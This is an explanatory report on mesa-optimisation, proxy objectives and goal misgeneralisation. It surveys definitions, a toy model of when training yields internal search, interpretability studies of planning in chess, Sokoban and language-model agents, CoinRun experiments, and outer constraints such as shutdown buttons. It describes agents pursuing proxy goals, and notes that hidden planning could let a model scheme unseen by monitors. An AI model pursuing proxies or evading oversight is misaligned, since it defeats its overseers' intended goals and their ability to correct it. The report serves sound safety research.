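# Proxy objectives in internal optimisers and the need for outer constraints

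## Optimisers that contain or produce other optimisers

An optimiser is a process that searches for options that score well on some criterion. A route planner compares routes by travel time, and machine learning algorithms compare versions of a neural network by how well each does at a task. Some optimisers produce other optimisers. Natural selection produced animals with brains that plan, and training can produce a neural network that plans. The owner of a firm sets up a purchasing department, which then searches among suppliers itself.

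The resulting system seldom works directly towards the goal it exists to serve. The purchasing department looks for low prices, which usually helps the firm make money, but not when the cheapest supplier delivers bad parts. Low price is a proxy objective, meaning one that matches the intended goal under familiar conditions but is not the same as it. Most of the vocabulary comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about powerful learned systems that pursue proxies, but the structure is the same in biology and economics. The practical problem is to find out what keeps a proxy in line with its goal, and whether anyone can safely remove the outside checks that do so.

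### What makes something an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, a rule that gives each option a score. The system must represent that function explicitly. Planning algorithms qualify, since they compare possible plans. So do learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. The usual learning algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve the score, then adjusts the weights accordingly.

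A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because nothing in it compares options. A person optimised the cap by searching through possible shapes and materials.

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a 2018 post by Filan, argues against defining optimisers by their effects. Under such a definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as optimising for water in the bottle, an example Filan credits to Abram Demski. A defender of the definition could exclude the cap on the grounds that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "optimiser" does, so Filan adds a harder case, his own liver, which is complicated. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, so it makes his bank balance far higher than it would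 otherwise be, but it still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances.

When circumstances change, a bottle cap that no longer fits lets the water out, whereas a planner can search again and find a new way to achieve whatever its criterion favours.

*The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour, as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) count as an optimiser any algorithm that one can naturally interpret as doing significant computational work to find a high-scoring object. None of these definitions settles every case. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that would let someone inspect a system's mechanism and decide whether it optimises. Hubinger and colleagues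 also admit that they assume internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. This uncertainty matters much more for a trained network, whose workings people cannot easily read, than for a planning program whose source code they can inspect.

### The maze where every door is red

When one optimiser selects or builds another, the first is the outer optimiser and the second is the inner optimiser. Machine-learning researchers call the outer one the base optimiser and the inner one, if it is learned, the mesa-optimiser. A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why the two optimisers' objectives need separate names.

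Programmers train an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, to find its way through mazes. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, and nothing else is. Now take two ways of scoring the agent:

- *D* = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.
- *R* = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

The programmers reward the agent according to *D*, but on the training mazes *D* and *R* give the same score to everything the agent could do, so the rewards cannot distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. The programmers then move the agent to a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. Walking to the door now scores 1 on *D* and 0 on *R*, and walking to a red object scores the reverse. An agent that seeks doors still succeeds, while one that seeks red things walks past the door and reaches a red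 object as skilfully as it navigated the training mazes.

The intended goal is what the programmers want. The outer objective is the reward *D*, the measure the outer optimiser selects by. The inner objective is the criterion the trained agent itself uses to choose between routes, and it is a proxy if that criterion is redness. The change from red doors to blue ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent is trained in and those it is used in. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the outer objective across such shifts, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on past training data.

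During training, the reward *D* influences which weights are kept. After training, the agent computes its actions from its weights and observations, and *D* has no further effect. If the inner objective differs from *D*, the agent therefore follows the inner objective.

An observer cannot always infer the inner objective from the agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system appears to pursue its behavioural objective. Formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from actions, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so the concept is not very informative about systems that do not search.

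### Two gaps

In the maze example so far, the reward is correct and the only fault is in what the agent learned. Suppose instead that the programmers wanted an agent that finds its way out of buildings, but rewarded it for reaching doors. Some doors open onto cupboards, so an agent that pursued the reward perfectly would sometimes end up in a cupboard, and the fault would be in the reward.

Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" to mean matching the outer objective to the intended goal, because the mismatch is between the machine-learning system and the people outside it. They use "inner alignment" to mean matching the inner objective to the outer objective, because both belong to the system. The same two mismatches can occur in a firm whose owner judges the purchasing department by its reported savings.

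| | Agent in a building | Purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimiser | Gradient descent | The owner |
| Inner optimiser | The trained agent | The department |
| Intended goal | Find the way out | A profitable firm |
| Outer objective | Reach a door | Savings reported each year |
| Inner objective | Reach something red | The lowest quoted price |

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) offered tighter definitions of outer and inner alignment. An outer objective is aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has an aim that people would not judge bad or dangerous. Inner alignment applies only to systems that run a search. For other networks, Hubinger used a broader term, objective robustness. One commenter objected that a model could achieve a perfect score by memorising the right answer to every item of data,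 without having a good aim. Hubinger had explained that he meant optimal answers on every input the model receives, including those it meets in use. He also conceded that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down where the reward has no clear meaning over the whole world.

Alex Turner objects to the strategy suggested by the distinction between inner and outer alignment. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises that strategy in three steps: capture what people want in a loss function (a score that training pushes down), train the AI on that function, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step adds either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

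The objection is a good reason not to treat the two gaps as jobs to finish one after the other, but a weaker reason not to use them for diagnosis. An agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to head for lit exit signs. Its inner objective would not match the outer one, but it would serve the programmers better than an agent that pursued doors. The distance between the inner objective and the intended goal is what ultimately matters, and the two gaps help to locate where it arose.

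### Whole networks and components

The phrase "inner optimiser" can refer to a whole neural network that carries out some process of optimisation, or to a small agent that has emerged inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the two and use "mesa-optimiser" only for the first. They generally picture the outer optimiser as a plain algorithm with no intention of creating anything.

Demski and Garrabrant study agents that are part of the world they act on, and are therefore made of parts that may work against each other. They imagine an agent that builds houses and starts a sub-agent to build the stairs. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it may sacrifice the rest of the house for them. If it has the whole goal of building a good house, it is a second house-builder, and dividing the task has saved no work. The sub-agent therefore needs a narrower goal that still depends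 on the main one, and nobody has a general method for specifying such a goal.

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable where people design every part. But designers eventually run out of ways to divide a task and fall back on trial and error. Searching a rich enough space of solutions can then produce an optimiser that nobody asked for, which combines the problem of parts with the problem of trained networks. The two also combine in ordinary engineering, for instance when a company installs a trained language model as one component of a larger program.

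This report covers both cases and uses the terms "trained network" and "component" where the difference matters, which is mostly in supervision. A component runs alongside the system that contains it, so that system can monitor and override it while it works. A trained network is usually put to use after its outer optimiser has stopped running, so the optimiser can't supervise it in the same way.

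### Three kinds of outer constraint

An outer constraint is a check that acts on an inner optimiser from outside and does not depend on its objective being right.

One kind is selection by real results, such as bankruptcy. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how a company can use any internal measures to run its business, such as the number of daily users, but eventually closes if those users never bring in a profit. This works without anyone having to identify which measure was misleading, but it is slow, since a large firm can take decades to fail.

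Limits on optimisation or reach take effect before anything goes wrong. If a buyer can approve purchases of only up to £5,000, no single mistake will cost more than £5,000, even if the buyer is badly wrong about what counts as a bargain. The limit also blocks good purchases above £5,000.

The power to correct or stop an optimiser is like the second brake pedal in a driving instructor's car. The pedal works whatever the learner believes about the road ahead, provided the instructor notices the danger in time.

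AI researchers have proposed counterparts of the spending limit and the brake pedal. *Optimization daemons*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, says that if an AI creates further reasoning systems, they should inherit its safety properties: low impact on the world, restraint in how hard they optimise, and a response to the same shutdown button. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent must keep its subsystems "weak, contained, or aligned". Weakness and containment are outer constraints, which exist for cases where the subsystem's objective is wrong, whereas alignment requires the objective to be right.

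Training is a form of selection by results, to the extent that its scores reflect what people actually want, but it constrains a network only while it continues. Anyone who uses the finished network must therefore keep selecting by results, impose limits, retain the power to intervene, or trust the inner objective. Branwen's essay argues that people can rely less on selection by results as inner methods improve, but should not drop it altogether while those methods lead anywhere other than the real goal.

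### Where the terms come from

The idea is older than its current terms. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar thought to Wei Dai, who raised it on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, and dates the Arbital article to "probably" 2016. Arbital uses "daemon" for an optimiser that forms when heavy optimisation acts on some other system, so human beings are daemons of natural selection. Jessica Taylor wrote two posts on daemons in February 2017 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. *Embedded Agency* first appeared in 2018, and a later revision adopted the terms of the June 2019 paper on learned optimisation. In that paper, Hubinger and colleagues wanted to retire the word "daemon", which had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound like people. They replaced it with "mesa-optimiser",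 using "mesa" as an opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the base optimiser and a meta-optimiser one level above. Branwen's essay reached a similar two-level picture from economics by asking why firms in competitive markets plan internally instead of trading. In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative and wrote that the conditions under which training yields a network that searches were very poorly understood.

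## When training produces a network that searches for itself

Gradient descent keeps whatever weights score well. A network can score well by storing habits, such as always turning left at a certain kind of junction, or by working out a route afresh each time. A few simple rules give perfect play in noughts and crosses, but other tasks vary too much for stored habits to be enough. Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might then build a searcher by treating optimisation as a limited resource, part of which can go towards making the network search for itself.

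### Spending the budget in training or in use

Optimisation power can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so ten bits are enough to pick out one option in about a thousand. The outer optimiser applies bits during training. The finished network can apply more each time it faces a task, but only if training has built the machinery for searching. A search during use deals only with the situation at hand, whereas habits fixed in training have to work in every situation the network may meet.

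In their toy model, the outer optimiser chooses *x* to maximise

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

where:

- *P* is the outer optimiser's total power in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *N* is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs its own policy (a rule for choosing actions).
- *x* is the power that the trained network itself applies in each situation.
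- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training must spend to get a network capable of *x* bits of search.

Training uses the remaining power, *P* − *f*(*x*), to tune habits, and divides it equally among the *N* situations. The formula therefore gives the total power applied to any one situation. Since the total available is *P*, *f*(*x*) cannot exceed *P*.

Suppose *P* = 1000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*², so that each extra bit of search takes more of the budget to build than the one before. The total is largest where its slope, 1 − 20*x*/*N*, is zero, which gives *x* = *N*/20. The budget caps *x* at 10, because building ten bits of search uses all 1,000.

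| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits from habits | Total bits per situation | Total with habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With ten situations, search adds a quarter of a bit to the 100 that habits alone would supply, so it is hardly worth building. With 200 situations, the whole training budget goes into search, which doubles the total. With more situations than that, *x* stays at 10, while habits alone would supply less and less, falling to one bit per situation at 1,000.

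Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. It treats situations as having nothing in common, although learning to drive round one roundabout teaches a driver most of what the next one requires. They admit that this overlap makes *N* vague, since its value depends on how finely one divides up an environment. The model also assumes that building a searcher takes the same effort however varied the environment is, because search works in much the same way everywhere. It adds bits from habits and bits from search as if they were interchangeable, and it assumes that the outer optimiser can jump straight to the best *x*, which gradient descent cannot do.

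The formula does not represent the criterion by which the network searches. In the maze with red doors, a network that searched for red things would get as much credit for its *x* bits as one that searched for doors. The model gives a reason to expect inner search in varied environments, but not to expect that search to have the right objective.

### What makes inner search more likely

Varied tasks can favour search, and so can pressure for short descriptions, even when there is only one task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on a single long and complicated maze. A list of every turn would solve it, but a general procedure for finding a path through any maze would be shorter. An outer optimiser that favours simple networks might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. The preference for simplicity can come from an explicit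 penalty on complexity, from a network too small to store long lists, or from the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions to their data. Compression gives no advantage when the task has no pattern to exploit, such as learning random labels.

A penalty on running time, by contrast, discourages search. A search takes more steps than a stored habit, so a network under pressure to answer quickly does better if training has worked out the answers in advance. Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, about boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates. They suggest that neither the circuit that solves a problem with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimiser. Memory relieves the time pressure, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them later does not have to finish its search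 before its next output.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach a searcher by small steps, nearly all of which improve the score. This may be a serious obstacle, because a partial search algorithm may not improve the score. There are more routes to a searcher in a network that can carry out a wide range of computations, while a table that stores a separate answer for every input can never become one.

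A network might also become an optimiser by learning to predict people. People often act as optimisers, so a network that predicts them well may need to reason about optimisation, and it could then reuse that ability to do its own optimising. The argument applies even if nobody asks the network to model people, as long as people produced its training data, as with language models trained on human writing.

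Designers control some of these conditions. They can limit running time, train many narrow systems instead of one general one, or write the search into the program themselves. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of the same analysis, describes a system in which the network supplies only the objective and ordinary code does the searching. The stronger the coded search, the less a network gains from developing its own. People can read the code and change how hard it searches, although the objective would still be learned.

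These were all hypotheses. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave theoretical arguments without concrete examples, partly because they expected inner optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Within a few years, other researchers were looking for it inside networks that play games.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) removes the tree search and studies the network that proposes moves. This network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move after one pass through 15 layers. It could be relying entirely on patterns in the current position or working out what would happen next.

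Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The researchers used three tests on these puzzles.

The first was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied its internal values for one square at one layer from the second run into the first. If the correct move became much less likely, the network had stored information it needed at that square. The square where the rook would land two moves later was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the landing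 square of the first move, patching the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They then examined attention heads, the components that move information between squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal values. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

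The tests give good evidence that the network uses future moves in its computation, at least in difficult positions with one clearly best line. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and reported that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, though this varies greatly between positions. Although the engine already had a coded search, looking ahead presumably still helped the network, which had learned to reproduce the results of tree search in one pass.

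A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move the same network would play if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. When they repeated the three tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as before, but the late layers shifted towards safe play. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of those where the network found the solution and then lost it involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. When they altered the network's internal values at layer 13 so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

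Safe play is a proxy objective here. It agrees with winning in most positions but conflicts with it when the winning move gives up a piece. The training target was not at fault, because the training procedure's own tree search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on these positions. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was higher for the correct move than for the one the network chose. So the network had looked ahead and could rate the result properly, but it chose its move on some other basis. With enough tree search added, the full engine found the right moves again.

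### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied agents that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards and no built-in model of what actions lead to. Each agent uses a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, and it runs the network's layers three times before each move. The varied levels, the memory and the time to compute should all favour inner search.

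In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decode from the network, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and did the same for the agent's own movements. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the decoded plans formed connected paths between boxes and targets, which grew from both ends at once. Sometimes a path ran into difficulty and the network replaced it with a longer one. Holding the agent still for five steps made the decoded plan a more accurate forecast of its later actions.

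They next edited the plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, they changed the internal values to mark the short route as unused and point towards the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a box's route and succeeded 80.6% of the time. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded 27.8% of the time for the agent's route and 4.1% for the box's.

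Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished having a plan from searching for one in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Their agent clearly had plans, since a probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the representation that the probe read moved the box as intended in 49.3% of cases on difficult levels, or 82.5% when they counted a success in any direction that did not lead to an obvious dead end. But they could not find a representation of how good each plan was, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the full sense.

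A year later, a team with several of the same members re-examined that network and reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read plans directly from particular channels of the network's memory, without a probe. Each of these "path channels" is a grid of values that matches the game board, and a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in that channel's direction. Erasing the contents of all 59 path channels reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

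The network builds its plans in stages. High values start at the boxes and targets and spread a few squares at a time. Obstacles add negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two routes leave the same square, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in this second study that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that they had found one.

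The claim is well supported for planning but less so for the objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so it favours short routes, but the values in the path channels do not encode length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because a short path finishes growing first and then suppresses its rival. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective function. Here the same values serve as both the plan and a rough score for it, and the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process, so inspecting the network would not reveal a rule that favours fewer steps.

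### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If it prepares for a later word, its internal values should represent that word before it writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count this as planning only if the representation causes the later word to appear and also shapes the words before it. In one of their tests, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right answer is "an accountant", so the model needs the noun in advance to choose "an" over "a".

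Hanna and Ameisen looked most closely at five Qwen-3 models. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the weights that training sets), reliably chose "an" when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented "accountant" and similar words, the models became less likely to choose the correct "an". Amplifying those features fivefold made "an" more likely in cases where the models had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models seem to choose by default.

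Rhyming requires a model to prepare further ahead. In a 2025 study described by Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote its second line, and changing that feature altered the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but the planned rhyme did not shape the rest of the line.

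In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal values at the line break with values from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models because they continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

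A probe alone would therefore have suggested planning at the line break in all three families, although only one model used the information there. The same caution applies to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which measures how much information a model's internal states and its later text share. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an internal feature both to represent a future word and to influence the text leading up to it.

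Even the positive results concern planning for a word a few tokens ahead, which is much more limited than planning for a goal in the outside world. But they cover only planning inside the network, and language models can also plan in written reasoning that people can read. Hanna and Ameisen point out that unwritten planning matters for safety because a model could use it to scheme without alerting a monitor.

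### Whether the worry depends on explicit search

Researchers have found internal plans and changed a system's behaviour by editing them, but they have not found a separate stored objective that they could read and compare with the intended goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, every inner optimiser has an explicit objective. If real networks mix partial search with habits, one might conclude that the account describes nothing that training produces.

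Search deserves the emphasis because a system that searches can adapt to new circumstances, so it can pursue a wrong objective effectively in situations where nobody tested it. Hubinger and colleagues also fear that search could lead a system to take extreme actions its programmers did not have in mind. If the objective is explicit, inspectors at least have something definite to look for.

The main reply is that the harm comes from what the system does. An agent in the maze might not search and instead have well-tuned habits for approaching red things. If those habits still work in new mazes, it will walk past the blue door as reliably as a planner would. Goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in situations unlike those of training, describes behaviour, so an observer can apply the term without knowing how the system works inside. Hubinger and colleagues concede much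 of this in a footnote, where they write that their ultimate worry is optimisation towards "some coherent but unsafe objective".

This definition doesn't cover bottle caps because it requires competence, meaning that the agent must keep reaching the wrong goal in new situations where it could easily have failed. A harder problem is that an observer can learn from behaviour only about the situations he has tried. Knowing the mechanism should help him predict behaviour in other situations, but the chess network shows how unreliable such predictions can be. Someone who had found only its look-ahead would have predicted the winning sacrifice, but the network would have played a quiet move.

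The behavioural reply is therefore right on the main point, that a system can do damage without explicit search, although search makes it more likely that a system will pursue a wrong goal flexibly and in a wide range of circumstances. Whether a system searches matters more for the choice of safeguards. A spending limit holds whether the buyer compares every supplier or always rings the same one, and an off switch does not depend on how a system chooses its actions either. But a plan to inspect and correct the inner objective requires one that people can find. Even in a Sokoban player with about 1.3 million parameters, researchers found a preference for short routes that is not explicitly represented in any part of the network.

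## Why selecting on results leaves the inner goal open

Training adjusts a network according to how well it behaves, whatever the reasons for the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues write this as two choices, one inside the other:

- The outer optimiser chooses the weights *θ* that maximise E[*B*(*π*)], where *π* is the policy that those weights produce.
- The policy *π* is the one that maximises E[*M*(*π* | *θ*)].

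*B* is the outer objective, *M* is the inner objective that the weights encode, and E means the average over the training situations. The outer optimiser compares weights by *B* alone, so *M* affects the comparison only through the behaviour it produces. Two inner objectives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score.

The formula assumes that the inner optimiser finds the best policy by its own standard. Real networks often don't, as when the chess network found the winning sacrifice but played a safer move. Dropping the assumption makes a good score even weaker evidence about the inner objective, because a network's mistakes can make a bad objective look good.

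### The button and the lamp

Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that values button presses and one that values lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training does not favor either. If someone later disconnects the button and installs a wall switch, the first agent will keep pressing the dead button while the second looks for another way to get light.

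Anyone who studied the training records in this case could work out that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives ten seconds after the press, when the lamp comes on. The outer optimiser still can't separate the two agents, because it selects on their behaviour and they behave identically. In the maze with red doors, even someone who read the records perfectly could not tell what the reward was for.

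If programmers wrote the search themselves, they could train the network only to predict the reward. This would help with the lamp, because training would correct a network that wrongly predicted a reward at the moment of the press, even if the mistake led to perfectly good behaviour. But it would not help with the doors, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a learned model of the reward is still underdetermined outside the training situations. A network that had seen only red doors could predict anything for a blue one.

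### How a wrong objective earns a good score

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways an inner objective can agree with the outer one in training without being the same. They imagine training a robot to clean floors.

Suppose a cleaning robot values the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a robot side-effect aligned, because the clean floor is a side effect of the robot pursuing its own goal.

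Another robot aims to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans as a means to that end. This is called instrumental alignment. If the robot later finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil, because that also fills the vacuum cleaner.

These robots differ in the direction of cause and effect. Hubinger and colleagues draw this as a graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that raising the first raises the second. In the general case, which they call proxy alignment, some quantity *X* has arrows leading to both objectives. For example, a robot might value the hours its motor has run. Driving around the floor would raise both the hours and the cleanliness, until the robot discovered that it could run the motor while standing still.

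If the outer objective is too complicated for the network to represent exactly, training can at best produce an inner objective that approximates it. Hubinger and colleagues call this approximate alignment. It can fail wherever the approximation error is large.

The last form, suboptimality alignment, depends on the robot's limitations. Suppose a robot wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It will clean diligently until it learns that the dirt still exists. In a more ordinary case, a simple strategy may suit both the robot and its owners, while a complicated one suits only the robot. The robot then behaves well until it works out the complicated strategy.

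| Form of agreement | Why the score is good in training | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | Pursuing the inner objective cleans the floor | A way to make the floor dirty again |
| Instrumental | Cleaning the floor serves the inner objective | An easier source of dust |
| General proxy | Some third thing serves both | A way to get the inner objective without it |
| Approximate | The two objectives are nearly equal | A situation where the error is large |
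| Suboptimality | The robot is making a mistake | The robot stops making it |

Most of the cases in the table suggest training the robot in more kinds of room. This helps less against suboptimality alignment, where a robot that passed every test can later fail in the same room simply because it has become better at thinking.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments designed to make an agent competently pursue a wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. A program generated new levels throughout training, so the agent could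 not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It did collect the coin somewhat more often than an agent would by bumping into an invisible coin by chance.

"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall. To find out which the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent had been trained with help from a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and in a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the critic had learned a proxy for the reward, and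 the agent had learned a proxy for what the critic rated highly.

In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys gave the agent a more frequent target than chests did.

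These behaviours might be ordinary failures, so Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test of competence. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal or following fixed habits. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading reliably to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeker, compared with 0.07 for a memorised route that failed when the starting point moved. They do not claim that any of their agents contained a search process, and the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments.

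More varied training helped a lot, while more training of the same kind helped less. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different team, reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. By contrast, in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right did only 3.63% better than a baseline in levels with the coin elsewhere, and that gain may have come only from avoiding lava and monsters.

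But agents did not always abandon the proxy so easily. In one maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a perfectly reliable guide.

### What an average score permits

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how common the revealing cases must be. They consider an environment with many levels, a true goal and a proxy goal, with all scores between 0 and 1. In some levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so an agent loses nothing by following the proxy. In others, which I will call telling levels, some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than *C* below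 the best possible on the true goal.

Following the proxy lowers a policy's score on a fraction *α* of the training levels and makes no difference on the rest. After training, this fraction rises to *β*. Training seldom finds the best policy, so the assumption is that it finds one whose average score is within a small amount *ε* of the best.

Theorem 1 states that if *α* is no larger than *ε*, some policy passes this standard in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift, and then falls more than *βC* short on the true goal. The proof takes only a few steps:

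1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level, choosing the costly way of doing so wherever there is one.
2. In the levels that are not telling, it loses nothing, by definition.
3. In the telling levels it loses at most 1, because scores cannot go below 0 or above 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most *α*, which is no more than *ε*.
4. After the shift, it loses more than *C* in a fraction *β* of levels, so its average loss is more than *βC*.

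Suppose a mouse can always reach the cheese for a score of 1, and in 999 training levels out of 1,000 the cheese is in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0 in the remaining level, so its average is 0.999. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score could therefore stop at this mouse. In a house where the cheese is never in the corner, its average falls from 0.999 to 0.

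A mouse that seeks cheese also passes, with a score of 1. The theorem concerns what could happen and does not give the probability of getting one mouse or the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out the tendencies of particular networks and training methods.

### Training against the worst case

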